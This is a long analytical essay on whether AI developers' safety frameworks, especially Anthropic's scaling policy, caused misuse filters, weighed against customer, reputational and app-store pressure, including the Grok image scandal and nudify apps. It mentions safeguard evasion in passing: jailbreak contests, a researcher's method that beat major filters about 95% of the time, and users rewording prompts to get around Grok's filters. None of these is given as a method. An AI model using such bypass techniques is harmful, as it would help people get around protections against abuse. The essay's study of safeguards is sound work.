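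Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, it could use the evidence to convince governments and competitors of the danger and persuade them to act too. This mostly failed, because the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are already available by the time such a trial ends.

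Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the company concluded that it might be unable to meet the highest levels of its policy alone. It then replaced some of its firm commitments, including its commitment to pause, with public goals.

A company has reason to grade its own policy generously. Anthropic's admission of failures makes its assessment more believable, but those failures also served as a justification for removing its most demanding commitments. The successes gave it a reason to adopt new public goals, which are meant to work as forcing functions.

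One of those goals, which Anthropic set in February 2026, was to find jailbreaks of its biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined by 1 January 2027. The company had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system. This fits Karnofsky's view that achievable goals work well, but Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had met it.

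### Did other developers copy Anthropic?

If Anthropic's policy led other developers to add safeguards, it deserves credit for those safeguards too. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. The short intervals and the documents' similar structure make copying plausible.

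But METR and Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, were also promoting it, so other developers might have adopted it even if Anthropic had not gone first. Promises to governments may also have led developers to adopt frameworks. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments lists its policy beside the Seoul commitments and a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. However, three leading developers already had frameworks when governments asked for them in Seoul. Karnofsky has observed that policymakers find it much easier to require what companies already do, so the early frameworks may have helped bring about the later promises.

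The spread of biological classifiers is harder to explain. Anthropic wrote that some companies had added classifiers similar to its own, but did not name them or give their reasons. OpenAI was using a monitor to block dangerous biological and chemical requests to its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, a month before Anthropic activated ASL-3. OpenAI may have learned from the plans Anthropic had published six months earlier. It may also have been responding to its own framework and tests.

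Several causes could have produced the same pattern:

- **Copying.** Developers saw that Anthropic could run such classifiers and still sell its models, and felt pressure to match it. Anthropic's policy would then deserve some of the credit for safeguards elsewhere.
- **Shared evidence.** The leading models improved in biology at about the same time, so each developer's tests gave similar warnings. Credit would go to whatever made the developers run those tests and act on them, which could include their own frameworks.
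- **Shared liability.** Once some developers had classifiers, one without them would have found it harder to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care. The threat of a lawsuit would then explain much of the spread, although the first developers to act would have helped to set the standard.

These causes cannot be separated by their dates, because better models, new frameworks and published methods all arrived within about two years. The evidence of copying would be stronger if a developer had added a classifier before its own tests gave it a reason to, or if internal documents cited Anthropic's example.

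### Tests and reports as a restraint

In May 2025 Anthropic wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why its new misuse safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that gathering the information in one place was useful because it made the weakest points easier to see. The report also affected later decisions. When staff considered exempting a customer or changing how a classifier worked, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. They could still make it, but they needed a reason they were willing to publish.

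The 2025 report did not stop Anthropic from scaling back a safeguard, but the next update let readers find out that it had done so and why. The 2025 report had described powerful offline classifiers that would search past conversations for jailbreaks. By February 2026, Anthropic had given them less emphasis because it had not found the results useful enough. It had also repeatedly changed its real-time classifiers, partly to reduce costs, though it generally paid outsiders to attack a significantly changed version before using it.

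Version 3 of the policy made this habit a rule. Anthropic must keep its practices in line with its latest risk report or disclose noteworthy departures, and should try to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

Dangerous-capability tests have had a similar effect. A year after adopting its policy, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic was evidently paying attention to the schedule if it reported such a short delay. But it then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

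These practices also have commercial uses. Anthropic reserves its most expensive biological trials for models below the frontier, where the results can determine whether a model needs ASL-3 protections. If it doesn't, the company can sell this cheaper model without the extra safeguards. Published reports can also reassure investors and large customers.

Even the classifiers can help a developer sell sooner. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while researchers refined the filter. The crude filter let Anthropic earn money from programmers and other customers in the meantime. But it helped only because Anthropic would not release the model unprotected. A developer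 willing to do that could have launched just as early and kept its biology customers too. Anthropic might have refused because of its policy, its leaders' own fears or the prospect of lawsuits.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a serious failure in the safeguard that Karnofsky had presented as a partial success. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms that contractors used to give feedback on Anthropic's models. According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) in The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records of what the classifiers would have flagged.

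Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of the checks were poor. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. It later had another model search the conversations for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards.

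The failure weakens Karnofsky's account. He credited the policy with getting many parts of the company to work together, yet one large part went without the classifiers for almost a year. The gap was still open when he made this claim in February 2026. In its risk report that month, Anthropic rated the danger from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, without accounting for the gap. The policy may still have made the filters much stronger for ordinary customers, but Anthropic's overall protection was weaker than the company believed.

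The disclosure is also evidence in favour of risk reports. Few customers would have noticed the problem, and admitting it shortly before a sale of shares was embarrassing. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to share. He was still troubled that such mistakes could last so long and affect so many conversations.

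Outside reviewers have since checked parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. The company removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Without METR's review, readers of Anthropic's report would have had only the company's judgement on that point.

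Anthropic had several reasons to invite this scrutiny. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that the company wanted to be accountable to the public without releasing information that was commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. It also mentioned the company's promise in the September 2026 accord with the White House. Version 3.0 of the policy called for external review only for much more capable models, so Anthropic was already doing more than its framework required.

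### How much weight Karnofsky's testimony can bear

Karnofsky has personal reasons to believe that the policy worked. He helped invent this kind of policy, began advising Anthropic on it about a year after its adoption, and joined the company full-time in January 2025. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not there when Anthropic made its original commitments. Karnofsky saw much of the preparation for ASL-3 from the inside, but he could not see how the same staff would have behaved without a policy.

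Parts of his account are unflattering to Anthropic, which makes it more credible. He described feeling enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the most dangerous capabilities, because the old policy would otherwise have required a very costly slowdown. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. But he was arguing for a looser policy at the time, so criticising the old one helped his case.

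"Something very much like" the policy could include a private target that the chief executive enforced, or a law, and either might have brought the same teams together. His evidence is therefore stronger for the value of a clear goal backed by leadership than for that of publishing a framework.

Karnofsky is also unsure whether the goal was worth the effort. Staff who spent months making models highly resistant to jailbreaks on a few subjects might have reduced risk more by making them fairly resistant on many. If so, the policy would deserve credit for the classifiers but less for making the world safer, because it drew people away from work that would have reduced risk more.

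He wrote that a framework a company adopts only to look good probably has little or no effect, and that the company will abandon it when it becomes costly. Frameworks depend on employees who take them seriously. Two developers could therefore publish identical policies and get very different results, and a framework's success at Anthropic is weak evidence that one would work at a company whose staff do not share Anthropic's concerns.

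There is little independent testimony from inside Anthropic. The company's official assessment agrees with Karnofsky's on the classifiers, but it was written to explain the policy rewrite he led. WDBO reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 because he thought the company and its competitors were developing AI irresponsibly. His complaint casts doubt on Anthropic's overall conduct, but it was not about whether the policy had improved the classifiers.

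Outside critics dispute that a framework's text controls what a developer does. Mowshowitz expects developers to change or find a way around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to take precautions with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. In both cases, the leaders' judgement would decide the outcome, with little effect from the written rule. Other critics of the rewrite argued that a commitment the company can revise whenever it likes was always weak.

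This objection is strong for decisions that leaders make themselves, such as whether to pause or release a model. It is weaker against Karnofsky's account of the classifiers, because an engineer or a sales manager cannot rewrite the policy and may treat it as fixed even if the chief executive could change it next month.

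## The view that frameworks work through reputation, and why credit is hard to assign

An engineer may treat a safety policy as fixed because missing its goals in public would embarrass the company. People who think markets would have produced most safeguards count this kind of reputational motive as support for their view. On a third view, both frameworks and reputation explain the safeguards, because a framework can give a developer a new reputation to lose, and the developer then adds safeguards to protect it.

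Karnofsky says this was part of the plan from the start. When he worked with METR on the idea in 2023, he hoped a company would try hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it had publicly linked to safe development. The commitments did not have to be unbreakable for this to work. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes the conditions for such embarrassment without mentioning it. A developer that wants to keep building more capable models has to succeed at the protective measures in its policy, and outsiders should be able to notice if it isn't keeping its commitments. An early defence of such policies, *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, credits them with "creating urgency around key protective measures". Neither text presents voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation.

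### What a public promise adds

Developers care about their reputations with or without a framework. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) reported on a meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners. They wrote that reputational risk often remains a key motive for safety measures where regulation is missing or still changing. If a safeguard comes from this general concern, a framework isn't needed to explain it.

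A promise can put a developer's reputation at risk before any harm occurs. Suppose two developers both protect their model weights poorly, and only one has promised to protect them well. Until weights are stolen, the developer that made no promise has done nothing newsworthy. The other is already breaking its word, and an auditor, a journalist or an unhappy employee can expose it. Promises help most against rare disasters, because a manager can reasonably hope to have changed jobs before one happens, but not before a promised deadline a few months away.

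A developer's safety promise may also give customers a reason to care about harm to outsiders. A bank that uses a chatbot loses almost nothing directly if the same model helps a terrorist. But the bank relies on the developer's promises about privacy and reliability, and it may trust those less if the developer breaks a promise about weapons. Nobody knows how much business a developer would lose this way, but the loss could be small, since investors hardly punished polluters beyond what the law made them pay.

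Some of the pressure comes from inside the company, because staff know that its leaders have publicly declared a goal. Karnofsky expects the goals in the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy to keep much of this pressure on, even though missing them no longer threatens to halt development. The company would still be embarrassed, its leaders would be annoyed, and performance reviews would reflect the failure. Most of this could happen even if few outsiders had read the policy.

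### Three causal patterns

At least three causal patterns could explain why a developer has both a framework and a misuse filter. In this diagram, an arrow means "helps to bring about".

```
Confounder:                 framework <-- sales to large firms --> filter

Mediator:                   framework --> reputation at stake --> filter

Several sufficient causes:  framework --> filter <-- customer demand
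```

In the confounder pattern, large business customers ask the developer for both a written safety policy and a product that will not embarrass them. The developer writes a framework and adds a filter to meet these requests, but it would have added the same filter without the framework.

In the mediator pattern, the framework puts the developer's reputation at stake, and the developer builds the filter to protect that reputation. Reputation is the immediate reason for the filter, but the framework deserves the credit because the developer would not have built the filter without the framework.

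If a safeguard has several sufficient causes, such as the framework and customer demand, each would have been enough to produce it alone. Epidemiologists face the same problem with disease. *Sufficient component cause simulations* points out that by the time researchers observe a patient, more than one set of causes sufficient to produce the illness may be complete. The set that was completed first is responsible for the illness.

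Suppose a framework requires a filter from January, and the developer's largest customer starts requiring the same filter in March. The developer added the filter because of the framework, but the framework's effect so far is only two extra months of filtering. From March, dropping either requirement alone would change nothing, but dropping both would probably end the filter. If the customer stops requiring it in September, the framework alone keeps the filter running, and its effect grows again. A framework that adds nothing today may therefore still be useful if the market changes.

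A safeguard can also need several causes at once. *The causal pie model* borrows an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. A light at home needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a source of power. If any one is missing, the room is dark, so each is 100% responsible for the light, and the total is 500%. Similarly, a filter may need both a policy that gives staff a goal and sales that pay their salaries. It makes no sense to ask what percentage of such a filter came from the framework and what percentage from the market, because the shares do not have to add up to 100%. The framework effect avoids this problem because it compares two outcomes instead of dividing one up.

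### The same numbers with opposite explanations

An invented example shows how easily a confounder can mislead. Ten developers sell mainly to large firms, and each has a 90% chance of running a misuse filter. Ten others do not sell to large firms, and each has a 30% chance. Frameworks have no effect on whether a developer runs a filter, but developers that sell to large firms are more likely to adopt a framework.

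| Type of developer | Chance of a filter | Adopt a framework | Do not adopt one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells to large firms | 90% | 8 | 2 |
| Does not | 30% | 2 | 8 |

The expected number of filters in each group is:

- **Adopters:** 8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3 = 7.8 out of 10, or 78%
- **Non-adopters:** 2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.3 = 4.2 out of 10, or 42%

Adopters are 36 percentage points more likely to have a filter, but the difference disappears when we compare developers of the same type. Among those that sell to large firms, 90% of adopters and 90% of non-adopters have filters. Among the rest, both figures are 30%. Controlling for this confounder gives the right answer, which is that frameworks have no effect on whether these developers have filters.

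Now suppose that ten of twenty similar developers are chosen at random to adopt a framework. Adoption gives eight of them a public reputation for safety to protect, while only two of the non-adopters have such a reputation, for other reasons. Developers with this reputation have a 90% chance of running a filter, and the others have a 30% chance. Only the row labels in the table change, and the totals are again 78% for adopters and 42% for non-adopters.

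This time the frameworks cause the whole difference. They raise the share of developers with a reputation to protect from 20% to 80%, and each developer that gains one becomes 60 percentage points more likely to run a filter. The share running a filter therefore rises by 36 points (60% of 60). But an observer who compares only developers with the same reputation at stake would again see no difference and wrongly conclude that frameworks do nothing.

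An observer cannot tell from the figures alone which explanation is correct without also knowing whether the commercial or reputational pressure led to the framework or the framework led to the pressure. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, discuss a general form of this problem, in which adding a variable to an analysis can make the estimate less accurate.

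Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, explain how controlling for a mediator by mistake distorts an estimate. If the entire effect runs through the mediator, the estimate falls to exactly zero, as in the example. If the effect also runs along other paths, the error can go in either direction. They simulated a study of education and breast cancer in which women with more education had a 2-point higher risk overall. More education also made women less likely to smoke, which lowered their risk. Controlling for smoking removed this benefit, and the estimated increase in risk rose to 13 points.

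The same kind of error could occur when estimating a framework's effect. Suppose a framework makes filters 36 points more common by putting reputations at stake, but 10 points less common by keeping staff busy with paperwork. Its true effect is an increase of 26 points, but someone who subtracted the effect of reputation would report a decrease of 10 points.

The market view gives frameworks too little credit if it discounts all reputational pressure, rather than only the pressure that would have existed without them. A developer that sold chatbots to banks before it had a framework already had reason to fear offensive answers, so the framework shouldn't get credit for that fear. But the developer could fear headlines about breaking its own safety policy only once it had one, so that pressure should count in the framework's favor.

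Credit is harder to assign in other cases. Anthropic's reputation for safety probably attracts customers who expect strong safeguards, and its 2023 policy probably helped build that reputation. By 2026, some customer demand that looks independent of the policy could be a delayed effect of it.

### Vague promises are hard to break

Missing a standard can embarrass a developer only if someone can tell that it has done so. Anthropic could admit to finishing a round of tests three days late because its policy set a schedule, but many commitments are much less definite.

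In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) measured how definite developers' safety frameworks are. They assessed twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises its decisions. One researcher scored each part from 0% to 100%, two others reviewed all the scores, and the team combined them into a weighted average. A phrase such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

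Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the low marks do not come only from an impossibly high standard. (SaferAI, the organisation that ran the study, had helped to write G42's framework.)

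The frameworks' weakest areas include those where failure would be most embarrassing. No developer scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its misuse safeguards, such as a success rate for jailbreaks below 1%. That seems too low for xAI, which set a numerical target of answering fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. Meta promised to reduce some risks to "moderate levels" but didn't define the term, so even a developer with a poor filter could say it had kept that promise.

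Vagueness weakens a framework, because staff and managers have less to fear from falling short. It also makes the framework's effect harder to measure, because an observer who finds a filter cannot tell whether the framework required it.

Some standards depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the version Stelling and colleagues scored, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer had created equally dangerous models without them. The practical argument for such clauses is that one careful developer may achieve little by holding back alone. But if every developer has such a clause, they can all lower their safeguards without breaking a promise.

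Stelling and colleagues assessed only what frameworks promise, so a developer with strong safeguards and a short document would score poorly, while one that ignored its commitments could still score well. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its tests), although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. Fear of embarrassment did not make xAI keep this commitment, even though the lapse was easy to see.

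A developer can also avoid embarrassment by changing the standard. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks when it came out in July 2025. xAI published the final framework in August without the thresholds. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold partly by whether AI could speed up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. The next version kept the words "substantially accelerating" but dropped the figure.

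Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions to study how often developers themselves disclosed such changes. Zhu counted an important change as disclosed only if the developer's own account of the revision identified the change and its direction. By this standard, developers failed to disclose 64% of the important changes. The figure fell to 30% when Zhu required only that the account mention that type of commitment. An AI system did the first round of coding and Zhu checked about a third of the results individually, but no second person coded them independently.

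Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them, failing to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. This gives the reputational view some indirect support, because a company that expected nobody to mind would have less reason to keep quiet. But it also suggests that fear of embarrassment can affect what developers announce more than what they do. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of its policy with every revision since version 2.2, which makes it harder for the company to change the policy quietly.

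Some vagueness may be justified. Stelling and colleagues note that flexible language may suit a framework meant to help a developer learn, since nobody yet knows which safeguards will work best. Karnofsky found that rigid commitments could push staff towards the wrong work. If they are right, a flexible framework could be better for safety than a strict one but give outsiders less evidence of what it had achieved.

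### Tests of timing, stringency and cost

Even if observers can't tell what a company would have done without a safety framework, they can still ask when a safeguard appeared, how strict it is, and what happened when it became expensive. The same questions apply to the café that put up a sign promising to throw away milk after two hours.

One test is **timing**, or whether the safeguard existed before frameworks did. A framework cannot be credited with creating a safeguard that came first. This is the clearest of the three tests because dates are often public. But the framework may still have made an older safeguard stricter or kept the developer from dropping it. A developer may also introduce a safeguard early because it is about to publish a framework that requires it.

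If a safeguard came after the framework, the framework could have caused it, but so could more capable models, more demanding customers or government pressure. This timing is more informative when the safeguard appears at a point the framework set in advance, such as the release of the first model to reach a threshold.

A safeguard's **stringency** can help show whether a framework deserves credit for it. If health inspectors allow milk to stand for four hours and customers cannot taste the difference, a two-hour limit needs another explanation. An AI developer's safeguard can be compared with what its business customers ask for, what app stores and cloud companies insist on, and what the developer would do to stop competitors from copying its models. A safeguard that goes no further than these probably owes little to a framework, but any part that does could be the framework's contribution.

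It is hard to tell how strict a filter would be if the developer had only commercial reasons to build it. Contracts with large customers are usually private, and a developer may build a stronger filter than its current customers need because it expects future customers to want one. Filters can also be strict in different ways. One that blocks more requests may be easier to jailbreak than a narrower one on which the developer has spent more effort.

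One test is whether a safeguard stays in place when it loses money. A café's rule of pouring milk away after two hours costs almost nothing when milk is cheap. If the price doubles and the staff still follow the rule, they must have a reason other than saving money. An AI developer pays for safeguards through computing bills, blocked customers and late releases. If it keeps a safeguard after these costs have clearly exceeded the commercial benefit, short-term profit cannot be the reason.

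A longer-term commercial motive might still explain why a company keeps a safeguard that loses it money this year, since the company may be protecting a brand worth far more. Whether that counts for or against the framework depends on whether the framework helped create the reputation at risk. If a developer abandons a safeguard when it becomes expensive, that is clearer evidence that the framework was either too weak to protect the safeguard or vague enough to allow the change. But many safeguards have never lost a developer much money, so their survival is little evidence that developers would keep them if they did.

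Leaders who are seriously worried about biological attacks may introduce safeguards early, make them stricter than customers need and keep them at a loss, whether or not they have written a framework. Such safeguards could pass all three tests, so the tests are better at ruling out customer demand than at proving that a framework made the difference. A decision is stronger evidence when the framework's wording led to a choice that the leaders' general concern alone might not have. Anthropic's early protection of Claude Opus 4 may be one example, because the company explained it by citing its rule about the burden of proof.

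## Misuse filters: pressure from business customers and app stores

In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI already had rules against misuse and a process for enforcing them, 39 months before the first safety framework. By the timing test, frameworks get no credit for creating general misuse filters, though they may have strengthened some.

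### Rules and filters for GPT-3

Customers reached GPT-3 through an API, which let their software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI (2020) explained that this allowed it to cut off abusers, which it could not do once people had downloaded a model. At first it admitted only approved customers. Before a customer could launch a product built on GPT-3, OpenAI asked who would use the product, how open-ended it was and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It said it would cut off products that had too few guardrails or that people used for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking popular support for a cause).

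Seventeen months later, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for GPT-3, citing its progress with safeguards. One of these safeguards was a free content filter that customers could build into their products. In *How does the content filter work?*, on OpenAI's forum, Giada asked whether the filter used a blacklist. The reply was only that it classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, and erred on the side of caution.

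Better filters meant more sales for OpenAI because they let it accept new customers immediately. They also affected what customers could do. For example, OpenAI banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, but it intended to allow acceptable uses in some banned categories as the system improved.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how experience changed the safeguards. The company had worried most about political disinformation, so it limited the length of GPT-3's outputs. A trial showed that these limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI also stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing the model, sometimes in ways it had not expected to be common, such as advertising dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies. It built its own classifiers for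 erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm.

This history rules out safety frameworks as the original cause, but it does not prove that OpenAI acted for money. The company had been studying malicious uses of AI since 2018, two years before it launched the API. It developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions, as part of its research on long-term safety. Customers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, partly because it was less likely to give harmful or incorrect answers. Commercial demand may therefore better explain why developers kept using this kind of training than why OpenAI started it.

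### Customers who want the harmful output

On the market view, customers press developers for safer models. Under its early rules, OpenAI also pressed its customers to add guardrails and threatened to cut them off if they did not.

Customer demand is unlikely to explain the whole list of forbidden content that OpenAI published in 2021. Five of its nine categories were hate, harassment, violence, self-harm and adult content, which would embarrass most businesses if their chatbot produced them. The other four were spam, deception, malware and political content. A customer might buy a model to produce these, and would not pay extra for one that refused. In Tsoy's formula for the market level of safety, b would be negative for such a customer, because safety training makes the product less useful to it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that what is useful to a customer can be bad for society. Its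 example was fully automated copywriting, which can help the people who publish the text while making online information worse for everyone else.

Developers still impose rules that many customers have no reason to request. Databricks, a data-software company, includes OpenAI's *Usage policies* in its documentation. The November 2025 copy forbids scams, academic dishonesty, election interference, and automating high-stakes decisions, such as those about housing and employment, without human review. A landlord who wants to process applications cheaply would rather not have the human-review requirement. Some large customers have openly pressed for fewer limits, as the US military did with Anthropic.

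OpenAI may have banned spam to protect its reputation, to avoid lawsuits, or because its staff thought spam was wrong. The first two motives are reputational or commercial, so the ban is compatible with a broad version of the market view, but it is not evidence that customers demanded a ban.

### What businesses want to block

Since most contracts are private, the tools that developers offer to businesses are some of the best public evidence of what businesses want. In October 2025 OpenAI released two classifiers, called gpt-oss-safeguard, that anyone could download for free. A company writes its rules in ordinary language, and the classifier applies them to prompts and answers. Previously, a company that wanted its own classifier had to collect examples of forbidden text, and collect more whenever it changed the rules.

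Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, wrote that a business might want, for example, to prevent its customer-service chatbot from answering rudely or revealing internal refund policies. OpenAI also promoted the tools to companies that handle sensitive information, such as medical and personnel records. In each case, the business itself would receive the complaints.

None of the examples concerns weapons. Businesses may care about weapons and assume that the developer has dealt with them, but a business that assumes this puts no pressure on the developer to do so.

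A business can also be satisfied with a filter that a skilled attacker could defeat. Anyone can download OpenAI's classifiers, so attackers can study them for weaknesses. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative still thought the release was useful. He told Nolan that he and his colleagues had recently stumbled on a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He expected determined people to succeed regardless, and valued the tools as a defence against less determined ones.

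Most of the offensive answers that worry a shop come from less determined users. Suppose that in a month, 1,000 ordinary users would provoke an offensive answer from its chatbot, and ten skilled jailbreakers would do so on purpose. A filter that stops 95% of the ordinary cases and none of the skilled ones would reduce the offensive answers from 1,010 to 60, which would probably please the shop. But if the ten jailbreakers wanted help with a biological weapon, the same filter would stop none of them. Ordinary customer demand can therefore produce a filter that works well by the customer's standards but does almost nothing against the most dangerous users.

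Nolan reported that Anthropic's models had become popular with businesses partly because of their reputation for stronger safety controls. Some observers suspected that OpenAI had released its classifiers to reduce that advantage. A weapons filter that no customer requested may therefore still help Anthropic win business.

It is hard to say how much. Nolan cited an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that the company had 32% of business use of large language models in mid-2025, compared with 25% for OpenAI. In coding, its lead was much larger, at 42% to 21%. Many of those customers may have chosen Anthropic simply because they thought its models wrote better code.

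### Apple's private threat to remove Grok

App stores can pressure a developer more directly, because they can remove its product from millions of phones. Apple threatened to do this to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which offers its chatbot Grok in a separate app and inside Musk's social network, X.

In early 2026, users discovered that Grok would readily undress people in photographs, including minors, and many shared the results on X. The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026), in a letter to Apple, cited a New York Times report on estimates that millions of sexualised images made by Grok had appeared on X within days.

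Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove both apps until Musk dealt with the problem. According to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, they warned that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" that their stores are safer than direct downloads. Apple takes a cut of payments in its store, and MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* noted that it has long defended its control of the store by arguing that its reviews protect users. Apple therefore had a commercial reason to act even if no iPhone buyer complained.

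Apple was largely silent in public. It told the senators what it had done in a letter dated 30 January, which NBC News later obtained. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* and The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describe the sequence:

1. After complaints and news coverage, Apple found that X and Grok both violated its guidelines and told the developers to draw up a plan for better moderation.
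2. xAI submitted an updated version of Grok. Apple rejected it because the "changes didn't go far enough".
3. The developers submitted revised versions of both apps. Apple accepted X but rejected Grok again, warning that it could remove Grok from the store.
4. xAI made further changes. Apple decided that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

xAI announced that it was limiting image editing to paying subscribers, restricting edits to photographs of real people and blocking image generation in some places. The subscription requirement is a weak safeguard, and could even have earned xAI money, since someone who wants to humiliate a classmate can pay for a subscription.

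Apple's letter does not establish that Apple instigated the changes, as MacRumors said, because xAI was under pressure from several directions. On 16 January, California's attorney general ordered the company to stop creating and distributing such images (Varona, 2026, *Calif. AG Orders xAI To Stop Enabling Sexualized Deepfakes*). The same day, Senator Adam Schiff's office announced a letter from eight senators to some of the largest technology and social media companies (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026, *Sen. Schiff Joins Sen. Blunt Rochester, Colleagues*). Any of these pressures might have been enough to produce some restrictions. Apple also had reason to look firm, because it was answering senators who had warned it against turning a blind eye.

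The two rejections are better evidence of Apple's influence. xAI had already made some changes in its first update, and it went further only after Apple rejected them. Apple's threat most plausibly deserves credit for the difference between the version it rejected and the one it approved.

That difference did not solve the problem. In April, NBC News documented dozens of cases from the previous month in which Grok had produced sexualised images of people without their consent. According to 9to5Mac, the number of images had fallen considerably since January, but some users could still put women into towels, sports bras or skintight costumes. Some had reworded their prompts. X responded that it and xAI prohibited such uses and had extensive safeguards, including prompt filters and continuous monitoring. Apple had asked for substantial improvement and apparently got it, but not a complete fix.

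xAI had published its safety framework five months before the scandal, but the framework's numerical target for filtering was about biology and chemistry. A developer could meet that target perfectly while its model undressed strangers. The case therefore suggests that a developer can add filters for reasons unrelated to its framework. It is not evidence about whether frameworks work for the dangers they cover.

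### Apps that change after they pass review

Grok is famous, so journalists and officials told Apple about its problems. The stores have had less success with obscure "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. Apple and Google both ban these apps, but in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 55 on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store. Three months later, Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) reported the group's finding that users could still reach such apps by searching for words like "undress".

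Many of these apps look harmless. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* described a study in which Cornell and Georgetown researchers found 420 face-swapping apps in the stores and tested 155. About 70% let users put a face onto a nude image with no technical safeguard, but none openly advertised this. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) described a common tactic in which developers submit an ordinary app, then add the undressing tool in an update once the store has approved it.

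In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 apps. He accused the companies of helping to sell illegal images by hosting the apps, processing payments and keeping a share. The city gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply, and could seek penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. Google removed all five apps Chiu had found in its store. Apple removed three of the eight in its store and warned the developers of four others, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*.

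The apps were still easy to find that autumn. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) tested the stores with four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls. Researchers tried 14 search terms in each store and tested the first 15 apps from each search on AI-generated pictures of women who did not exist. The stores blocked a few terms, such as "nudify", but not innocent ones like "AI photo editor". Every account could download dozens of apps that undressed the women in the pictures. Parental controls made little difference, because both stores base age ratings on what developers tell them.

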